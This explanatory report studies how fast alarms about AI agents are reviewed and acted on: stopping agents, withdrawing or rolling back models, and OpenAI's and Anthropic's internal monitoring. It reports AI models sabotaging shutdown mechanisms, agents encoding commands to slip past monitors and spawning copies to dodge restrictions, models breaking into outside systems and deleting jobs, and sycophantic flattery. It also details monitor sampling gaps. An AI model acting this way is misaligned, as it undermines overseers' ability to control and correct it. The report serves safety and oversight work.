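In the incident.io data, the time from alarm to first human message nearly doubles at night. The typical company received 23% of its pages during sleeping hours. Shift changes add further delays. The slowest alert in the university study took about five days to close, because the study counted the time when analysts left tickets open.

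Agents can keep working while alarms wait for review. Anthropic mentions that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has their work ready for engineers to review in the morning. If such agents raise 3 alarms an hour around the clock, they raise 72 a day. A reviewer who clears 6 an hour can clear only 48 in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows by 24 a day even though alarms arrive at half the rate the reviewer clears them.

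The backlog is worse after a weekend, because the same agents raise 189 alarms between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. If the reviewer reviews them in order, the last one waits almost four working days. A company can hire reviewers in other time zones, or have the monitor pause any agent that raises an alarm outside working hours.

### Letting another model triage the alarms

Another AI model can judge alarms first, much faster than a person can, and pass only the serious ones to a person. Li and colleagues' system investigates an alert in under four minutes and handled 53,849 alerts over several months. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used this check by default. The check hands over to the user after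 three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how much work triage can save. Among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and a slower second check of the flagged calls cut the rate to 0.4%. If each review took ten minutes, a person would need about 140 hours to review the false alarms from the first check, but under seven hours to review those that remained after the second.

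But triage can also dismiss true alarms. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first check alone missed about 7% and the two checks together missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. The sample is small, but the increase in misses is a direct result of removing false alarms. Triage also cannot catch a harmful run that the monitor never flagged.

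A second model with similar training may also fail on the same cases as the monitor, so its agreement adds less evidence than a designer might expect. Anthropic's experiment suggests that even people and models tend to miss the same commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Two related models would probably share more of their misses. An agent's own explanations could also mislead the model that checks it, so Anthropic withholds them from the check.

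Errors can also pass from the model to the people who rely on it. Li and colleagues found that an earlier AI tool at the same company reported a high success rate, but a manual audit found a rate of 64.7%, largely because the tool made up plausible findings. In the university study, the assistant once invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. Analysts also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports. Sometimes this was justified because they knew the local network better, but later readers would not see that the assistant had expressed uncertainty.

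It is safer for the model to gather context and a person to judge, at least where the person has time to review. The university's assistant worked this way, and its three main users estimated the time saved at roughly 30% to 50%. In a busy queue, response time falls even more. If a review takes six minutes instead of ten, the reviewer can clear 10 alarms an hour instead of 6. If 5 arrive each hour, the average response time falls from an hour to 12 minutes. But the evidence must be quick to check. Analysts hardly used the assistant until it attached screenshots of its sources, which let them verify a finding without repeating the search.

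### Measuring review with test alarms

True alarms may be so rare that a team goes months without learning how it handles them. It can find out sooner by adding harmless test alarms to the live queue. Anthropic's experiment was harmless in a similar way, since approving the dangerous command never ran it. For a monitor, each test can be a recording of a simulated harmful run, sent by the same route as a real alarm. Reviewers should know that tests occur but not which alarms are tests. During a test, their stop command should act on a dummy agent. The team should also check how often reviewers stop agents on ordinary alarms, because someone who stops every agent would pass every test.

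Tests take up reviewing time, so they need to be infrequent. With 5 real alarms an hour and a capacity of 6, an extra test every two hours would double the average time to two hours, while one test per eight-hour shift would add about nine minutes. But infrequent tests produce results slowly. Even if reviewers handle 60 tests in a row correctly and on time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

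For each alarm, the team should log when the monitor sent it, when someone opened it, when that person reached a judgement and when they acted. It should record the median and the 90th and 95th percentiles together, as incident.io also recommends. In the queue example with 5 alarms an hour, the median is 42 minutes but the 95th percentile is three hours.

Teams should calculate separate review-time percentiles for nights and weekends. They should count unanswered alarms as the slowest, because leaving them out would make the team look faster than it is. They should also measure the total time directly. Adding up the 95th percentiles of the separate stages usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total, because few alarms are slow at every stage.

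If a model triages the alarms first, the tests have to enter the queue before triage. People should also check a sample of the model's results. At the internet company, practitioners check ten investigations a day and have found more than 96% of them successful. Checking ten a day reveals common errors quickly, but an error that affects one alarm in a thousand would take about 100 days to appear.

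## How long it takes to stop an agent, undo its actions or withdraw a model

A decision to stop an agent has no effect until someone carries it out, which can take from less than a second to more than a day, depending on how much has to stop. The first four times in the table are estimates based on how such systems work, and the fifth row is based on two public cases.

| Stop | What has to happen | Time to carry out |
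|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The program that runs the agent refuses a command | Under a second, plus the time to check the command |
| End one run | The program stops calling the AI model and kills the commands it has started | Seconds |
| Revoke credentials | Every service stops accepting the agent's passwords, keys and tokens | Seconds to hours |
| Halt all runs of one type | A shared switch or a list of running agents stops every copy | Seconds to minutes |
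| Withdraw a deployed model | The developer and its cloud partners refuse requests for the model | Under five hours from a written order (Claude Fable 5); about 24 hours to bring back an older version (GPT-4o) |
| Stop all training and use of a model family | The developer halts training, internal use and customer access, and secures every copy | No timed case |

### What keeps running after a stop

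An AI model only produces output. When it outputs a request to delete a file, a separate program carries it out. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so conventional measures can stop it whatever the model writes. Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. The scenarios were artificial, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it is a good reason to build stops that work even if the agent doesn't comply.

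Blocking one action leaves the agent free to try another route. If a monitor blocks a delete command, the agent may write a script that overwrites the same files. Blocking the action is enough when the agent has made a simple mistake, but if the agent keeps looking for a way around the block, the monitor has to stop more than that one action.

Ending an agent's run can leave work it started going in the background, such as a script, a scheduled job or a second agent. If the script in the September deletion case had kept running for ten seconds after its agent stopped, it would have deleted about 5,400 more files. If each agent runs in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), the owner can stop everything inside it by switching that machine off, but requests the agent has already sent to other systems still go through.

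Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. An agent halted halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in both systems and others in neither. Perez compares this with chemical plants, where operators shut equipment down in a set order because cutting the power can cause the chemical release they want to prevent. Pausing an agent is often the safer first step, since it preserves the state of the work while someone decides whether to finish or reverse it.

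Revoking credentials works even when nobody knows where all the parts of an agent are running. But many services accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If tokens last an hour and the agent renewed its token ten minutes before the revocation, it can keep working for another 50 minutes. A company that needs to cut off access within five minutes has to issue tokens that last no longer than that, or use services that check for revocation on every request. It also has to revoke any other keys the agent could have found, such as the token in the PocketOS case.

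Halting all runs of one type makes sense when every copy may share the fault, for instance after a bad update. The simplest method is a switch that each agent's program checks before every step. The program cannot check the switch while a tool is running, and because long calls take up most of an agent's tool time, an agent in the middle of a call is usually in a long one. The switch should therefore also kill calls in progress. Copies that run outside the company's systems, such as on a developer's laptop, may never check the switch.

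Making an agent easier to stop can also make it easier for the wrong person to stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The program that stops the agent should therefore check who gave the order, rather than leave the agent to decide whether the order is valid.

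### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

To withdraw a model, its developer has to shut off access through its own apps, its API and its cloud partners. Agents built on the model can no longer use it, but their programs keep running and may switch to a fallback model if their owners have set one.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later Anthropic withdrew both, after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and Amazon alerted the US government.

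Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the day from unnamed sources, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the written order. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserve copies of the notices to customers.

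| US Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its findings with officials | Axios |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes | Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. (if the notice uses UTC) | Anthropic posts that it has suspended access | IsDown |
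| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 by this time | Axios |

Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. Access ended about nine hours after the call and just over four and a half hours after the written directive. The process took about a day from Amazon's warning, and deciding took most of that time.

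Much of the argument was over how serious the finding was. Anthropic held that the bypass had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company at first refused to do anything, while a source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. An agreed severity scale might have shortened the dispute, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

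Even the last four and a half hours were probably not all technical work, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others spoke with officials after learning that the government would impose the rules. It is not public when the engineers received their instructions. Anthropic posted its notice about 70 minutes before the time by which Axios says users had lost access. Those 70 minutes may be closer to the time it took to withdraw access, although the work could have started before the notice went up.

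The stop was also broader than the directive required. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the model because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The stop affected Claude.ai, the Claude API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. A company that wants to be able to cut off only some users at short notice has to build a way to identify them beforehand.

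Lifting the stop took much longer than imposing it. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a first group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, more than 18 days after the withdrawal. Fable 5's return to outside cloud platforms was a separate step.

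People who expect a stop to last for weeks will want stronger evidence before they act on an alarm. An early stop would be easier to accept if the conditions for resuming were set beforehand. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to replace ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, while keeping the service running. An update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

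OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a model update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

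OpenAI finished rolling back the update about four days after it finished rolling it out. The rollback itself took only one of those days, so earlier detection would have helped more than a faster rollback. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because early users liked the update.

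The rollback took longer than the Fable withdrawal partly because replacing a model is harder than removing one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI had to keep the service running for them throughout. OpenAI says it took 24 hours over the rollback to keep the system stable and avoid introducing new faults. It completed the rollback for free users first, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. In a more dangerous case, a company could probably go faster by accepting some disruption, or by switching the model off and letting users wait.

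The change to the system prompt shows that a quick partial fix is useful while the full one is under way. A prompt change suits a model with a bad manner better than an agent that is doing damage, because it still relies on the model following instructions.

### Stopping a whole model family

The widest stop covers every version of a model, including those in training and those that only the developer's staff use. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 similarly defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training run, the model and all derivatives that the developer controls. Engineers would have to halt the training jobs, end internal agents and tests, close customer access and secure the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

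Anyone else who holds the weights, such as a customer or a thief, could keep running the model on their own machines after the developer withdraws it. Perez also notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because weights are quick to copy.

In the known cases, companies paused or reversed only part of a model's development. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview in February and frozen some of its training environments in April. Perez, whose account of these cases draws on the companies' own statements, does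 not say how long the steps took.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A developer could have this capability and still take a long time to use it. Microsoft addresses speed more directly in its 2022 internal standard by asking developers to describe their rollback plan and state how long it takes to reach every endpoint.

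### Undoing what the agent did

A rollback can reverse some of what the agent did before the stop. The simplest kind restores a snapshot, which is a copy of the data at one moment. If the company in the cloud storage example took its last snapshot of a database at midnight and an agent damaged the database at 14:40, restoring the snapshot would also erase 14 hours and 40 minutes of everyone else's work.

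Recovery to a point in time avoids most of that loss. The system keeps a base copy and a log of every later change. To recover, it restores the copy and replays the log up to the moment just before the damage. Roughly,

restore time ≈ size of the copy / copying speed + period covered by the log / replay speed

where the replay speed is how many hours of changes the system can reapply in an hour. Suppose the database holds 2 terabytes, the system copies 200 megabytes a second, and it replays changes ten times as fast as they originally happened. Copying takes 2 hours 47 minutes and replaying takes 1 hour 28 minutes, a little over four hours in all. With hourly snapshots, the replay would take only four minutes, but the copying would take as long as before. Some storage systems can open a snapshot without copying it first, which may cut the whole recovery to minutes.

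Engineers also have to find the right moment to restore the database to. This is easy after a single deletion but hard if the agent altered a few records an hour for a week while employees were changing others. In that case, engineers can restore an old copy alongside the live database and use it to replace only the damaged records. This takes longer but keeps the employees' changes, and it requires a log of which changes the agent made.

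A rollback only undoes changes in the system it runs on. If the agent ordered goods at 14:20 and the company restores its database to 14:00, the order disappears from the company's records but the supplier still ships the goods. The company should save the damaged database and the agent's log before restoring anything, since they may be the only record of what it still has to fix elsewhere.

Some effects cannot be rolled back. The recipient of an email may have already read it, so the sender can only send a correction. A leaked medical record is worse than a leaked password because its owner cannot replace it. Reversing a payment usually needs the help of a bank or the person who received it. Similarly, going back to an older version of GPT-4o changed the answers users got from then on, but it did not undo what they had already done on the newer version's advice.

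### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's *The Law of Stop* (October 2026 version) examines how often AI systems are stopped at all. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 of these to develop the method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements with rules fixed beforehand and decided some of the hard cases personally.

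Nothing stopped the system in 972 (80%) of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it, such as a company withdrawing its product or a court or agency issuing an order. Only 32 were stopped in real time by a technical cutoff.

Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 cases. In 340 of them a stop was available and nobody used it. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, usually the legal or institutional authority to order one (506 cases) and less often the technology (126 cases). For agentic systems, the missing element was usually the technology (30 of 35 cases). This supports building the means to stop an agent before deploying it, but the evidence is thin because only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots.

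The 80% is not the failure rate of stop mechanisms, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news and the database therefore contains too few successes. The coding rules also do not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete, so a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, counts as "no stop" whatever the company did next. The coding records whether a stop happened but not how long it took, so it cannot be used to work out how many stops came too late to help.

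Some of the judgments are also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only about 60% on feasibility. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and changed five. The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The main result is more robust, because deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86%.

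### Stop drills

The 340 unused stops suggest that having a stop is not enough. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but people are more likely to use a stop they have been told about.

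A stop drill also times the people who use the stop. The team starts a test agent on a harmless task, such as writing the time to a file every second. The agent should also start a background script, launch a second agent and hold a live access token, since these are the parts most likely to survive a stop. The monitor then raises an alarm, and whoever is on call responds as usual. The drill ends when the last part of the agent stops writing. The time from the stop command to the last entry is the execution time, and the time from the alarm to the same entry is the full response time.

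The team should decide in advance what counts as a failed drill, for example any activity more than five minutes after the alarm. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual decision-maker is unavailable. The team can practise large stops, such as withdrawing a model, on a small share of traffic, though this will not show whether every cloud partner can be reached. Drills should include restoring service, because a team that has never restored it will hesitate to stop anything.

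As with the test alarms for reviewers, a run of successful drills proves less than it seems to. If a stop fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of n drills in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a team has run 30 drills and all succeeded. This would happen 21% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%, and 4% of the time if it were 10%. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a record with no failures would occur 5% of the time. For 30 drills, that rate is 9.5%, or about one failed stop in ten. For n drills with no failures, the limit is approximately 3/n. A single failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%.

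Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, or almost six years of weekly drills. Software can run that many overnight if the test covers only the technical part, from the stop command to the last activity. Teams can run far fewer drills of the part that involves people, so its failure rate will stay uncertain for years. This is another reason to use an automatic pause, which a team can test hundreds of times.

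The calculation also assumes that real stops resemble the drills. Thirty successful drills with one test agent on a quiet afternoon are weak evidence that the switch would stop 1,000 agents at night, when the fault that set off the alarm may also have broken it.

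## How AI companies respond to alarms

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they monitor the agents their own staff run, and they respond to alarms differently. OpenAI pages people, who should pause the activity unless they can show within half an hour that the alarm is false. Anthropic's newest monitor stops the agent first and then notifies a person, but it covers only some of the company's agents. The two companies have mostly published rules and targets. Actual times are public for only a few incidents, with delays ranging from 90 minutes to several months. There is very little comparable information about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

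### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that checks the work of its internal coding agents. It covered 99.9% of their traffic and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time. The monitor had access to all of an agent's inputs and actions, as well as its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI also used older models to check the same records, which lowers the risk that a model overlooks misbehaviour by another copy of itself.

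The monitor read each record after the agent had acted, and the more serious cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes. A reviewer then needs more time to read the record, decide whether to stop the agent, and carry out the stop. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these conversations, which averaged about seven a day. If each takes 10 to 20 minutes, one person would need between one and two and a half hours a day, so queues should rarely be a problem, though it is harder to have someone available overnight.

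Some agents had encoded their commands to get past monitors, or called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. Others had tried to upload files to the public internet. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for the most serious cases, such as a model that consistently schemes against its developer. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that by March nobody at OpenAI had handled a real top-level alert from this monitor.

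It is hard to tell how much the monitor missed. OpenAI points out that the monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mostly from custom or local setups. If those runs were about as long as runs elsewhere, there were still tens of thousands of them in five months. The bigger gap was in research workloads such as training and evaluations, which got much less of this monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in evaluations.

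### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI set out new rules in its technical report on that break-in. It is extending the monitor to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

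The last rule pauses the agent when the reviewer is unsure, whereas many alarm procedures let the agent keep working while the reviewer investigates. The rule also limits the slowest reviews, which are hard to see in an average. In the earlier queue example with 5 alarms an hour, one alarm in twenty took more than three hours to clear. With a 30-minute limit, the team would have paused those agents long before then.

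The rules still allow an agent to work for an hour before anyone has to pause it, if the notification takes the full 30 minutes and the review takes another 30. Carrying out the pause adds to that. Severe alerts may well go out faster, but OpenAI gives no separate target for them. At the median pace in *TraceLab*, an agent takes about 720 steps in an hour, more than the 500 steps of the intrusion in the earlier example. The rules suit harms that take many hours or days to become irreversible, but they cannot stop a database deletion that takes nine seconds.

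The outcome also depends on how staff interpret "conclusively". A team that knows a pause will ruin an expensive training run has a reason to call an alarm false as the deadline approaches. OpenAI could check for this by having other people re-examine a sample of cleared alarms, especially those cleared just before the deadline.

OpenAI plans to have the evaluation end automatically after "a short period of time" if nobody answers a page, but in August it was still building the system. The incident.io data suggest that unanswered pages are common enough for this to matter. If the short period is five minutes, an unanswered alarm will stop the agent sooner than one that an engineer investigates, which may leave it running for 30 minutes. Pausing the agent when the page goes out, and using the half hour to decide whether to resume, would avoid this.

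OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test. A new protocol will define who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service. Rules on who may approve a return to service would fill a gap that Perez found in existing laws, standards and company policies.

OpenAI recommends that customers use the "auto-review" mode in its coding agent, Codex. In this mode, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks a risky call or asks the user about it. None of the staff rules above apply to customers, so a company that uses Codex has to decide who responds and how fast.

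### Anthropic's offline monitoring

Anthropic's main system for its internal agents works offline, reviewing actions after the agent has taken them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes two AI monitors. One reads only what the agent wrote, while the other also reads the prompt, which shows what led up to it. The share of traffic they check varies widely by source. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the same rates.

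Sampling affects both the chance of detection and the delay before it. If a monitor checks each call at random with probability s, the first check after a warning sign comes on average 1/s calls later. The last column applies this formula to Anthropic's rates.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Average calls until the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent programs | 100% | 1 |
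| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 20 |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent programs, read with the prompt | 25% | 4 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, read with the prompt | 0.2% | 500 |
| A further sample of all traffic, read with the prompt | 0.02% | 5,000 |

A monitor that samples 0.2% of tool calls checks one in 500 on average. At the average pace in *TraceLab*, 2.6 tool calls a minute, 500 calls take over three hours, and most sessions end long before that. A session with the median 25 tool calls has about a 5% chance of being checked at all. At a 25% sampling rate, the chance is over 99%, and the first check comes within a couple of minutes on average. The rates can overlap, so some traffic gets checked sooner than it would at a single rate. At the end of August, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal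 use of its frontier agents, so the gaps have probably narrowed.

A second stage filters the alarms from both monitors before a person sees them. It discards 95% of the alarms from the monitor that reads the prompt. Researchers read about 50 runs a week by hand. Anthropic tested the second stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five transcripts, the true rate at which such transcripts reach researchers could be from about 28% to 99%.

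The second stage has also filtered out real incidents. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrates on the pathways to catastrophe that worry Anthropic most. Designers should therefore record the time when an alarm passes the last filter, rather than the time of the first flag.

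A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring. The monitor that reads the prompt caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks its model is unlikely to find and use such weaknesses without being told about them. It keeps the details out of the public version so that future models do not learn them from training data.

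Anthropic's process after a researcher finds something is much less formal than OpenAI's. Staff report the behaviour on Slack, the company's internal chat, and decide how much effort to spend investigating it. They may then reverse the agent's actions, look for similar ones and patch the weakness. The April update sets no deadline for these steps and does not specify what happens if nobody picks up the report. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well these investigations work.

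A delayed response is easier to defend for harms that Anthropic can undo. The company presents offline monitoring as a layer of defence against threats it can recover from, and its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. For a reversible harm, the last step that can still be prevented may be days away, so a Slack message sent after the weekend may be early enough.

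Anthropic also argues that a late alarm can still prevent later attacks, because a misaligned model that attacks once will probably attack again. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(exactly one attack) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So in roughly 63% or more of cases, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

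But the 63% includes the cases with no attack. At p = 1/n, the model never attacks in 37% of cases, attacks once in 37% and attacks more than once in 26%. About 58% of the cases with an attack have only one, so there are no later attacks for a late alarm to prevent. The argument is much stronger for a model that attacks often. If it attacks three times on average, only about 16% of the cases with an attack have just one. Offline monitoring therefore protects better against a model that attacks repeatedly than against one that waits for a single good chance.

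### Anthropic's automatic stop

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August 2026 it added a classifier that monitors internal security evaluations for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

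When the classifier detects an attempt, the test run stops automatically, so the response time no longer depends on how quickly a person reacts. The person who gets the alert only has to work out what happened and whether to start again. Such a strict rule suits evaluations because a false alarm interrupts only one test run, which staff can repeat. In a customer's live system, the same rule might leave a data transfer half finished.

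Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models learn by trial and reward. The company had to modify the classifier so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Anthropic had paused these environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review or a newer version of the classifier. It also asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run continuously and end any run that goes beyond its agreed scope.

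The automatic stop doesn't cover most everyday use of agents inside the company. According to the April update, the most autonomous internal agents run either in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, or with the auto-mode classifier, which blocks dangerous commands. Anthropic had not tested either safeguard against the catastrophic pathways described in the update, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two safeguards.

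A fast alarm also helps less if people wrongly dismiss it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's demand for conclusive evidence addresses the same problem.

### How long problems went unnoticed at Anthropic

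Anthropic has disclosed usable times for several incidents, and in all of them noticing the problem took far longer than dealing with it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key for Anthropic's models, and they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. That is less than 1% of the two weeks, so halving the response time would barely have reduced the exposure.

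A second case took about seven months to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, which turned up no further incidents of similar severity.

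The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the longest gap, in which an error left contractors' traffic without the filters for eleven months. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of what they would have flagged, so there were no alarms. A monitor therefore needs a regular test signal. With an hourly test message that is harmless but should trigger the filter, staff can learn of a fault within the hour because the expected alarm doesn't appear.

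In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions led it to launch more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

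### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

GovAI knew of no company other than OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about its offline monitoring of internal agents. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may monitor their agents closely, but outsiders have no published figures from them for coverage, review times or unanswered alarms to compare with those above. Someone buying an agent from one of these companies would need to ask for the figures directly, since its practice may differ from OpenAI's.

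### What outside evaluators have published

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well offline monitoring works, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. It asks companies to report how much of their output they monitor, what share of test attacks gets through every filter to a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how much time passes between an attack and its detection. The last figure would be the most useful for estimating lead time. A company could measure it with the same test attacks by logging when each one starts and when a person opens the alarm.

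Outside evaluators may eventually supply such numbers. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Earlier reviewers had less information. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not watch staff handle an alarm. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

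The deeper access first produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company responds to alarms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which shows the limits of the arrangement. Response times should be easier to publish, since a median and a 95th percentile would tell competitors little of use. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, have also assessed how OpenAI's models behaved in the July incident and plan to publish their findings.

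In a September 2026 letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said, when asked, how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

### Legal reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

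| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |
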